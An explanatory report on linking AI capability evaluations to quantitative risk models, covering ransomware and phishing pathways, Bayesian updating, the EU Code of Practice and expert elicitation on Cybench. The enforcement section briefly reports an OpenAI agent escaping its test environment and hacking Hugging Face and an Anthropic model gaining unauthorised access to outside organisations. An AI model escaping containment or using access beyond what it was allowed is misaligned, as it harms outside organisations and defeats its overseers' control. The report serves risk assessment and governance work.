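# How AI risk models are connected to evaluation results and risk indicators

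## Risk models, indicators and what the EU Code asks for

A risk model is a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe its steps are. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long built such models using event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial failure, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes. They assign probabilities to the branches. In recent years, companies developing the most capable AI systems have begun to do something similar for the harms their products might cause, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over an AI system.

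The same companies test their AI models extensively. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks), a simulated attack or a trial with human users. The result is usually a number, like 60% of hacking tasks solved. A risk model requires different numbers, such as the chance that a criminal group breaks into a hospital this year. Deriving these numbers from evaluation results is still an open problem.

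### A ransomware attack in four steps

A small example with invented figures shows where the difficulty lies. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One pathway, meaning one chain of steps from an AI capability to the harm, might run like this:

1. A criminal group gets into a company's network, for instance with a deceptive email.
2. The group spreads through the network until it has an administrator's powers.
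3. It copies and encrypts the company's files.
4. The company cannot restore the files, and pays.

Each step has a chance of success, given that the previous one succeeded. If these chances are 20%, 50%, 80% and 25%, multiplying them shows that 2% of attempts end in a payment. If criminals make 2,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $2 million, 40 attempts succeed and cause $80 million of harm a year. The four chances, the number of attempts and the cost per success are the model's nodes, the quantities in it that can vary.

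If the criminals get an AI model that raises their chance of success at step 2 from 50% to 75%, successes rise from 40 to 60 a year, and the harm rises from $80 million to $120 million. The extra $40 million comes from uplift, which is how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI system than without it.

Each piece of evidence applies to particular nodes. An evaluation in which the AI model attacks a mock company network is evidence about step 2 but not step 4, which depends on whether the victim kept backups. A police report on a gang that used a chatbot to write its emails is evidence about step 1. Trends in the outside world, such as growing sales of ready-made ransomware kits on criminal forums, are evidence about the number of attempts. Doubling the number of attempts would double the harm even if every test score stayed the same.

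The mock-network score and the volume of kits on sale are key risk indicators (KRIs), measurable signals used as proxies for the level of a risk. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable signal of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of malicious requests that an AI model refuses. Leading indicators, which can include test scores, tend to change before harm occurs, while lagging indicators, such as the total of ransoms paid, change only afterwards. Incident reports can be both, because a report on a small or failed attack comes after that attack but may give early warning of a larger one.

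### Thresholds on tests, and thresholds on risk

AI companies commonly do something simpler than this. A company publishes a safety framework, which is a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. In it, the company names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will apply stronger safeguards. If a test shows that a model has reached the threshold, the safeguards must be in place before the company goes further. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, counted three such policies by June 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At a summit in Seoul that year, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which they would regard a severe risk as intolerable.

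The method's main advantage is that a company can run the tests today. Its weakness is that it leaves out how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting these thresholds seemed mostly to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how probable that harm was. In the ransomware example, this means looking only at step 2. The resulting threshold may be too strict if most victims have good backups, or too lax if the number of attackers has doubled since the company chose it.

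*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that someone, ideally a regulator, first set a risk tolerance. This is the greatest risk, in likelihood and severity of harm, that a developer or society is willing to accept. In US aviation, for example, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. One of the paper's illustrations for AI is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. The developer then uses a risk model to turn the tolerance into two thresholds, one on a KRI and one on a KCI. These keep the if-then form, since reaching the KRI threshold obliges the developer to meet the KCI threshold, but they are now based on a stated tolerance. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third.

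In the ransomware example, suppose the tolerance is $20 million a year of added harm. An AI model that raises the success rate at step 2 to 75% adds $40 million, so its safeguards must deny the AI's help to at least half of the attempts. If a later model raises that rate to 90%, successes rise to 72 a year and the added harm to $64 million, so the safeguards must deny help to about 69% of attempts. The share of attempts that must be denied help is the KCI threshold. The KRI threshold is the test score that corresponds to a 75% or 90% success rate at step 2. The calculations are easy once that score is known, but it has to be established separately.

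Campos and colleagues propose choosing benchmark tasks by surveying experts. In their example, experts decide over several rounds which cybersecurity task an AI model would have to complete to add ten percentage points to the probability that a crime group gets malware into a large listed company. Scores on a benchmark made of such tasks would have a real-world meaning from the start. Campos and colleagues also want developers to monitor external KRIs, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. If the safeguards could not reach the required KCI threshold, development would stop until they could.

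The one pairing that Campos and colleagues work through is roughly this: if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain "security level 3" to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They label the example fictional and concede in a footnote that establishing such links "remains challenging" with current methods. The example also shows how a safeguard can miss its target, because the security level grades protection against theft of the model and doesn't cover criminals who simply open an account. For that pathway, the developer needs a KCI on misuse, such as the number of times users get round the model's refusals. Campos and colleagues list both kinds of KCI, but a developer has to write out the pathway to see which one a given threshold requires.

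### Scores as inputs

At the end of 2025, much of the same team developed this point in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines risk modelling as the combination of scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. It argues that most published attempts at estimation stop at measuring capabilities, even though capability scores are "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". Somebody deciding whether to release an AI model needs estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be, which a benchmark score doesn't provide.

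They give several reasons why a benchmark score cannot replace an estimate of risk. A score leaves out who the attackers are, whom they target and how the harm occurs. It also measures the capability imprecisely, because performance on one benchmark usually depends on several abilities. Analysts who start from scores also tend to quantify whatever has a test, whether or not it matters most. Mapping out the scenario first lets them see which step contributes most to the risk, even if no test exists for that step.

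Multiplying the steps together can also mislead, because attackers learn from failed attempts. If their first hundred deceptive emails fail, they will write a better one next, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in. The ransomware example leaves out this effect by using a flat 20%. Bayesian networks are one of the tools Touzet and colleagues review for representing such dependencies. They are diagrams of nodes joined by arrows, in which each node's probability depends on the nodes that point to it.

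The argument is logically hard to dispute, since the ransomware model has six nodes and the mock-network test informs only one of them. But it leaves a good deal open about how to apply the method in practice. Touzet and colleagues write that developers would ideally evaluate every step under nearly real conditions and draw on records of past incidents. But the records are thin, and they regard test environments that close to reality as intractable. Modellers therefore fall back on expert judgement, which they revise as evaluation results and incidents come in. Touzet and colleagues list "validated mappings from lab capability evaluations to real-world risk" as future work. The method depends on such mappings, and in December 2025 some of its firmest advocates did not claim to have them. The two papers also don't count as independent support for each other, because they share several authors,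 all at the research organisation SaferAI, and both argue from concepts and from the practice of other industries without testing a risk model against events.

### Are the estimates good enough to act on?

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had raised the main difficulty in June 2024, which is that risk matters most but is harder to measure than computing power or capabilities. They compare limits on the computing power used in training, limits on capabilities and limits on risk itself (their "risk threshold" is the risk tolerance above). Computing power is easy to measure but is a very imperfect proxy for harm, and capabilities are a better one.

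They favour a limit on risk in principle, but judged the risk estimates of the time too unreliable to settle a decision. Past incidents supplied little data, and the harms in question are mostly improbable and enormous, the kind for which risk estimates are least reliable in any field. Companies knew what their models could do and how people used them, while governments held the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points, so neither had all the inputs. A company that may release a model only if its risk estimate is low also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and wide uncertainty makes that easier.

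They recommend using the estimates one stage earlier. A company defines its risk tolerance, builds a risk model, finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed the tolerance, and uses that level to help set its capability threshold. Decisions about actual AI models then rest mainly on the capability threshold. A company might leave its threshold unchanged despite the estimate if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or sees large benefits in the capability.

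This resembles the SaferAI proposal in that Campos and colleagues also treat capability as the most important KRI, and both groups use a risk model to turn a risk tolerance into a test threshold. They differ on how binding the result should be. Campos and colleagues would halt development if a KCI threshold is missed, whereas Koessler and colleagues treat a risk estimate as one consideration among several. Which approach is right depends on how good the estimates are, which is an empirical question. Koessler and colleagues agree that better estimates should carry more weight.

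Their arrangement still depends on the estimate, though. If the estimate is bad, the capability threshold based on it will contain the same error for as long as it is in use, and the error is harder to see in the threshold than in the estimate. The advantage is that people argue over the estimate before they know how the next model will score.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The EU's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, is one voluntary way to show compliance, though following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies. Independent experts chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its Safety and Security chapter. They assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Providers that follow the chapter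 must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The Code's glossary has no entry for KRI or KCI, but it includes many of the same ideas under other names. "Systemic risk modelling" is a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. "Systemic risk tiers" must be measurable, and signatories must define them in terms of model capabilities, so they closely resemble capability thresholds.

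| Measure | What signatories must do | Required link to the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Develop risk scenarios, "appropriate" in number and detail | One or more for each risk they have identified |
| 3.1 | Gather model-independent information, using methods such as incident databases, forecasts and expert panels | Informs the design of evaluations |
| 3.2 | Run model evaluations, including open-ended testing | Methods must suit the AI model and the risk |
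| 3.3 | Model the risk | Must build on the scenarios and take into account the information from risk identification and analysis |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Must take into account the same information, plus that on serious incidents |
| 3.5 | Monitor the AI model after release | Informs the judgement of whether the risk is acceptable, and updates of the Model Report |

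Evaluation results and monitoring data both count as information from risk analysis, so signatories are formally barred from ignoring their own tests when they model or estimate a risk. But the requirements to "build on" scenarios and "take into account" results are loose. Suppose a provider writes out the four ransomware steps, runs a hacking benchmark, discusses the score and concludes that the cyber risk is "moderate", a form of estimate that the *Code of Practice* itself gives as an example. The Code does not require a documented mapping from scenario steps to tests, so the provider need not record which step the benchmark tested. It also need not record how much a different score would have changed the estimate.

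The order of work also differs from the SaferAI proposals, where the scenario comes first and determines what to test. Measure 3.2 ties the design of evaluations to model-independent information and to the risk in general, without mentioning scenarios. Scenarios appear in Appendix 3.2, which covers capability elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out an AI model's best performance. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant scenario. If the scenario involves a well-funded gang, for example, they must push the model as hard as such a gang could. This requirement sets how hard to test but doesn't specify which step of the scenario to test.

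Other provisions in the *Code of Practice* come close to requiring the missing link between evaluation results and harm. Evaluations need external validity, meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for the AI model's behaviour outside the test, but this requirement does not extend to the harm that behaviour might cause. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must justify how their tiers ensure that each risk is acceptable, which is difficult without some argument from capability to harm. Measure 7.2 is perhaps the most useful, because it requires signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must do this in the Model Report, which a provider has to give the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) for each model. A provider could write "AI-assisted ransomware attempts double", which would in effect be an external KRI, but it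 could also write a condition too vague for anyone to check.

The *Code of Practice* requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk modelling. Its glossary defines this only in general terms, as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and defines best practice as whatever providers of these AI models accept among themselves as best. The Code lists eight kinds of evaluation method and eleven of post-market monitoring, but it names no risk modelling methods, such as fault trees or Bayesian networks. This leaves the standard for risk modelling in effect undefined. Signatories must keep a justification for any state-of-the-art method they rely on and give it to the AI Office on request, so the phrase will probably come to mean what the AI Office accepts.

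The Model Report must also contain the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates with a justification, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Providers must update the report when something materially undermines their case for release, which can include a serious incident, a near miss, or a development that weakens the external validity of the tests. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk, so outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a provider has connected its tests to its scenarios.

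### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of AI models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

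The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their specific duties under the Act. The requests followed a summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, relayed by Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

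In a further round of questions, more closely related to risk models, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response, according to a Rapporteur news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A company with a working risk model could answer the second question by listing which nodes it had revised and by how much. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the replies and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

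## The probability theory of updating a risk model

When a test result or an incident report comes in, an analyst has to change the probability at one or more nodes of the risk model and then carry that change through the other nodes to the estimate of harm. Carrying the change through is mostly multiplication, but deciding how much to change a node is harder because it depends on how well the test tracks what the node represents.

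### From the steps to the annual loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the arithmetic for attacks that people carry out with an AI model's help. If every step must succeed, the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the steps:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded, as in the ransomware example.

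Some steps can succeed in more than one way. An attacker might get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and either is enough. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail. This is the OR rule:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

If the deceptive email has a 20% chance of working and the software flaw has a 12.5% chance, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.30. Adding the two chances would give 32.5%, which is too high because it double-counts the cases where both routes work.

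The OR rule can overstate the risk when both routes lead into the same later steps. Applying it to two complete attacks, one by email and one by software flaw, treats the later steps as two independent tries. The modeller should instead combine the routes first and then multiply once by the probability of the later steps. An attacker may also have to commit to one route, because trying both would risk exposure. For that case, Murray and colleagues use a "choice" rule, under which picking one route excludes the others.

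The yearly harm is then:

Annual loss = actors × attempts per actor × P(success) × damage per success

Murray and colleagues keep the number of actors separate from the number of attempts because AI can affect them differently. It may tempt new people into crime and also let existing criminals work faster.

None of these quantities is known exactly, so they ask experts for a lowest, a highest and a most likely value, and fit a probability distribution to each answer. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly draws a random value for every node and calculates the annual loss. The results show, for example, how likely the loss is to exceed $1 billion. Each repetition takes all its values from one expert's distributions, so if that expert is pessimistic about every step, the calculated loss reflects this.

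The resulting range is narrower than the real uncertainty. The experts' ranges cover only uncertainty about each node's average value, so Murray and colleagues expect the method to understate the risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. They also set the "leak" term to zero. This term is a standard allowance for pathways the modeller has not thought of.

### Looking up a value, or weighing evidence

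A test result can enter a risk model in two ways, and they can give quite different answers.

Murray and colleagues use an AI model's benchmark score to look up a node's value. They rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts how likely an attack step would be to succeed if a given task were the hardest that the AI model could reliably solve. They do this for about five tasks, plot the answers, and interpolate between them to get a curve. When a new AI model comes out, they use its score to read the node's new value off the curve.

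The alternative is to treat the capability as a hidden node and the test result as evidence about it. A capable AI model will usually pass and an incapable one will usually fail, but there are exceptions, so the result should change the analyst's belief without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

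odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an attack has four steps. Steps 1, 3 and 4 succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of what the AI model can do. Step 2 succeeds with probability 0.8 if the model helps and 0.5 if it doesn't. Before any testing, the analyst puts the chance that it helps at 0.3. The average probability of success for step 2 is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, and the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.59 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.085.

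The analyst now runs a test that the AI model passes with probability 0.9 if it helps and 0.3 if it doesn't. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so it raises the odds that the model helps from 0.43 to 1.29, and the belief from 0.30 to 0.56. The chance that step 2 succeeds rises to 0.67, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises to 0.096. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14. It lowers the belief to 0.06 and the chance of a successful attack to 0.074.

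If 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year and a success costs the victim $1 million, the expected loss is $85 million before the test, $96 million after a pass and $74 million after a fail.

Looking up the value instead, with 0.8 for a pass and 0.5 for a fail, would put the chance of success at 0.115 after a pass and 0.072 after a fail. This moves the estimate further because it assumes the test measures the capability perfectly. Experts can correct for that by drawing a flatter curve, but the curve then combines their doubts about the test with their doubts about the attack, and they have to redraw all of it if someone later improves the test.

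Bayes' rule also provides a check on the analyst's honesty. The AI model will pass with probability 0.48, and the estimates after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the probability of each result, average to the prior of 0.30. A developer therefore cannot expect a test to make an AI model look safer on average. If the developer's estimate falls after a fail but stays the same after a pass, the developer is making a mistake.

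### Duplicate tests and weak tests

Suppose the AI model also passes a second benchmark made up of nearly the same tasks. An AI model that has passed one of these tests will almost certainly pass the other, whether or not it would help an attacker, so the update should use the probability of the second pass *given the first*. If that is 95% for an AI model that would help an attacker and 90% for one that would not, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06 and the belief moves from 0.56 to 0.58. An analyst who mistakenly treated the two benchmarks as independent would multiply the odds by 3 again and raise the belief to 0.79.

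Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the benchmark with the most relevant tasks for each node. This is safe, but it loses any information the other benchmarks could have added.

A fail can also mislead. The likelihood ratio of 0.14 assumed that a helpful AI model fails only one time in ten. If poor capability elicitation makes a helpful AI model fail half the time, the likelihood ratio of a fail is 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, and the belief drops only to 0.23. An analyst who still lowers it to 0.06 is treating poor elicitation as evidence of safety. This is a realistic worry because experiments have found several reasons why tests understate what AI models can do.

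| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the AI helps | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.30 | 0.085 |
| Pass | 3 | 0.56 | 0.096 |
| Fail | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.074 |
| Two near-duplicate passes, wrongly treated as independent | 9 | 0.79 | 0.106 |
| Fail after poor capability elicitation | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.082 |

### Steps that no test touches

The values in the last column of the table vary little. Even if the analyst knew for certain whether the AI helps, the chance of a successful attack would be either 0.072 or 0.115, which differ by a factor of 1.6. No amount of testing at step 2 could produce a larger difference.

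Suppose that the 0.3 for step 1 was a guess, and the true probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6. After a pass, the attack then succeeds with a probability between 0.016 and 0.193, a twelvefold range. Another benchmark would not narrow this range, so the analyst would do better to find out how often attackers get into networks. The number of attackers could matter just as much. With 25 groups, the expected loss after a pass is $48 million, and with 100 it is $193 million.

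Sensitivity analysis means varying one input at a time to see how much the result changes. Murray and colleagues recommend using it to decide what to measure next. They expect it to identify quantities such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage first, because these are not limited to a maximum of 1 as probabilities are.

### Steps that move together

In the example only step 2 depends on the AI, but an AI model that is good at one part of an attack will often be good at others. Suppose that all four steps depend on the same hidden capability, and each succeeds with probability 0.8 if the AI has it and 0.5 if it doesn't. After a pass, the average probability for each step is 0.67, and multiplying four of these gives 0.20. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the analyst should multiply the four probabilities separately for a capable and an incapable AI model, then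 average the two results, weighted by how likely each kind of model is. This gives 0.26, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by nearly a quarter.

Modelers usually give steps that share a cause a common parent node, so that one change updates all of them. Murray and colleagues do this for causes such as an attacker's skill, but they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, even though more people might attempt an attack that is more likely to work. They say this was for computational reasons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to build nine cyber risk models.

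### A Bayesian network for phishing

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, reviews the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and finds that they generally lack probabilities. It proposes making fuller use of Bayesian networks by breaking each threshold down into nodes and calculating the probability that it has been crossed.

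Every node in such a network has a few possible states, whose probabilities add up to 1. For instance, a node for the quality of AI-written attack code might have the states "novice" and "expert-level". A node with no arrows pointing to it needs a starting probability for each state. Every other node needs a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. When someone enters an observation, software recalculates the probabilities for the other nodes.

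Updating also works backwards, from outcomes to causes. In the worked example, an attack is 1.6 times as likely to succeed if the AI helps. One successful attack by a group using the AI would therefore raise the probability that the AI helps from 0.30 to 0.41. One failed attack would lower it only to 0.29, because most attacks fail whether or not the AI helps.

When data is scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary dataset, with a larger dataset for a more confident expert. For example, if an expert estimates a 30% chance of success with confidence equivalent to ten cases, the estimate counts as 3 successes in 10 cases. If 20 of 40 real cases then succeed, the combined estimate is 23 out of 50, or 46%. The expert's estimate has less influence as more real cases are added.

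The case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access. It starts from a sample threshold in which AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or the threat landscape shifts rapidly. One component of this threshold is social engineering, which includes phishing. The nodes under phishing include the AI's command of language, the credibility of the message, the type of attacker, the detection rate of defences and how quickly defenders adapt. An illustrative network connects nodes like these to the outcome of whether an employee opens a malicious email.

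They also list the evidence that could inform each group of nodes:

| What AI changes | Evidence about attackers | Evidence about defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Realism of the messages | Standard benchmarks; attempts to get round the AI model's refusals and filters | Adversarial tests of filters and of tools that detect AI-written content |
| Targeting and personalisation | Standard benchmarks; threat intelligence | Loss of detection accuracy on personalised messages; studies of staff retraining |
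| Automation | Tests of planning, tool use and autonomous action; price and availability of criminal AI services | Time taken to contain an attack; how often organisations update their defences |
| Volume | Past counts of attacks; attackers' access to powerful AI models; uplift at different skill levels | The AI model's refusal rate; cost and likely uptake of defences |

Much of this lies outside what an AI company normally tests, and some of it, such as the price of criminal services, isn't a fact about the AI model. The hacking evaluations that companies favour wouldn't measure how often an employee clicks on a link, for example, and they fit some nodes better than others. In capture-the-flag exercises, the AI has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. Jackson and colleagues consider these exercises valuable for showing whether the AI can create expert-level attacks. Question-and-answer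 benchmarks test its knowledge but may be a poor measure of its skill as an attacker. Simulated networks show whether it can sustain a long operation on its own.

In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, fully automated, personalised phishing emails got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. The study also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. A rough calculation shows why both findings belong in one network. If every inbox had a filter that good, only about 1.5% of the emails would be delivered and clicked on. If half of the inboxes had one, the figure would be 28%. The share of inboxes with a good filter therefore matters more than anything the experiment measured. The AI models it tested are also now two years old.

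Jackson and colleagues also report 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. This is good evidence about the total volume of phishing but weak evidence about AI's share, because the total also reflects other changes over those five years.

The case study does not provide likelihoods. It says that benchmarks should inform the node for realistic content, but not how much more probable a given score would be if the AI could write convincing messages than if it couldn't. It acknowledges that "no standardized method yet exists for translating evaluation results into probabilistic estimates". It includes only small, illustrative networks, and it found that plenty of information exists but will take a lot of work to extract and combine. Some of that information is also biased, since companies that sell protection against phishing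 have a reason to overstate the threat. The proposal is best read as a design for a risk model that still lacks most of its numbers.

### How the two methods compare

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) has since compared the Berkeley and SaferAI methods, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. People behind both proposals helped write the paper, so the comparison is not independent, and it does not conclude that either method is better.

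The SaferAI method, described as scenario-based risk estimation, starts from a particular attack, follows its steps and produces a range for the annual damage. The Berkeley method starts from a threshold and models the wider conditions that decide whether it has been crossed, including defences. It produces a probability that could trigger a response such as a pause in deployment or an audit. Both methods use a Bayesian network, but in the SaferAI method Murray and colleagues fix the attack in advance and look up node values from benchmark scores, whereas the Berkeley network is meant to take in evidence of any kind at any node.

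That flexibility requires many probability estimates. A node with five others pointing to it, each with four states, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations of those states, and few experts could supply them with any confidence. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who react to each other.

The scenario-based method has a different weakness, incomplete coverage. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in their cyber example but model only some of them, favouring attacks that have been common in the past. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe enough to release.

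Neither method has solved the problem of correlated steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Estimating all of these correlations can add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a reason to keep risk models small. Participants also doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor.

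They came closer to agreement on using several risk models side by side. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs. Using several models is sensible, but the warning about duplicate tests applies too. If two teams consult the same experts and use the same benchmarks, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

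### Checking and revising a risk model

Researchers can check flood models against records of past floods. They can't check AI risk models the same way, because the catastrophes these models cover have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. Workshop participants did not resolve this difficulty, but they identified some partial checks.

Sensitivity analysis is one way to test whether a risk model is stable. If the result hardly changes when a node's value varies widely, an error at that node matters less. Another way is to check whether the nodes keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. A model can be stable by both tests and still be wrong.

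Comparing individual nodes with experiments is more informative. In an uplift study, for example, researchers might give novice hackers access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task. The paper recommends comparing the result with the risk model's estimate before using it to update the risk model, because a risk model will naturally agree with data already used to adjust it. One of the checks in the Berkeley proposal is whether a network's output correlates with the results of adversarial testing. A correlation likewise proves little if those results are already among the network's inputs.

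Real-world losses can also be evidence against a risk model. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly figures compiled by a consistent method show no effect, the modellers should review their estimates. A forecast of a "significant" increase would be much harder to refute.

For revising a risk model, participants favoured keeping a register of its assumptions, with the evidence for each and the degree of confidence in it. When something new is learned, the people who maintain the model can then see which assumptions it undermines. Participants did not agree on how often to update, but they generally thought that events should prompt revisions, and not the calendar alone. Such events include:

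- the release of a much more capable AI model
- a new kind of attack
- a new evaluation result
- the failure of a core assumption

The EU's *Code of Practice* combines both approaches in its rules for updating the Model Report. Neither the Code nor the workshop paper specifies how much the estimate should change for a given change in the evidence. Likelihood ratios written down before the test would specify this.

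### Bands instead of single numbers

When nobody can defend a probability like 0.3, let alone 0.085, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses likelihood levels that each cover a range of probabilities. The top level covers chances between 1 in 10 and certainty, the next covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and lower levels continue in factors of ten, with a separate bottom level for the practically impossible. Six severity levels run from "marginal but non-trivial", which starts at one death or $10 million of damage, to "globally catastrophic", which starts at 500 million deaths. A table gives a risk level from 0 to 9 for each combination of likelihood and severity.

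Test results still count in this method, but the assessor decides how much. Suppose a test shows that attackers get round a safety filter 30% of the time. Wisakanto and colleagues ask the assessor to consider how closely the test conditions resemble the scenario, and then record the figure as partial evidence for the filter step. This avoids false precision, and the written reasoning lets others challenge the judgement. But two assessors can give the same test quite different weight. When their estimates diverge, they compare their reasoning, and if the estimates still differ, the method keeps the highest.

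Bands also hide small changes. In the worked example, the chance of a successful attack is 0.085 before the test, 0.096 after a pass and 0.074 after a fail. All three are in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, so the test doesn't change the final rating. Wrongly counting two near-duplicate passes gives 0.106, which crosses into the top band and, for a "severe" harm, raises the risk level from 6 to 7. Uncertainty also builds up along a pathway. If an assessor's highest estimate for each of four steps is ten times the lowest, the highest estimate for the whole attack is ten thousand times the lowest.

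## Expert elicitation studies that map benchmark scores to attack steps

Looking up a node's value from a benchmark score requires a curve that links the two. Nobody has the data to plot this curve, so experts have to estimate it. SaferAI has published two attempts to do this with cybersecurity experts, a pilot on a single attack step in March 2025 and nine risk models of whole cyberattacks in December 2025.

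### The malware pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines one step of a longer attack. In its scenario, a criminal group has used a deceptive email to get into a large listed company and now has to create malicious software and run it there. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success at 25% without a language model. The experts estimated how that chance would change if the group had unrestricted use of an AI model of a given ability.

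The pilot expressed ability as the hardest task the AI model could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Each task has a "first solve time", which is how long the fastest human team needed. The researchers picked five tasks with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The easiest involves finding hidden text in a malicious script, and the hardest requires getting past a web firewall and running commands on the server behind it.

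Of twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and nine came to the two-hour online workshop. Two left halfway, and the team excluded two more who had misread the question, which left five for the harder tasks. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task to read a description, make an estimate, discuss it and revise it. These are the ranges of their final estimates:

| First solve time of the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
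|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

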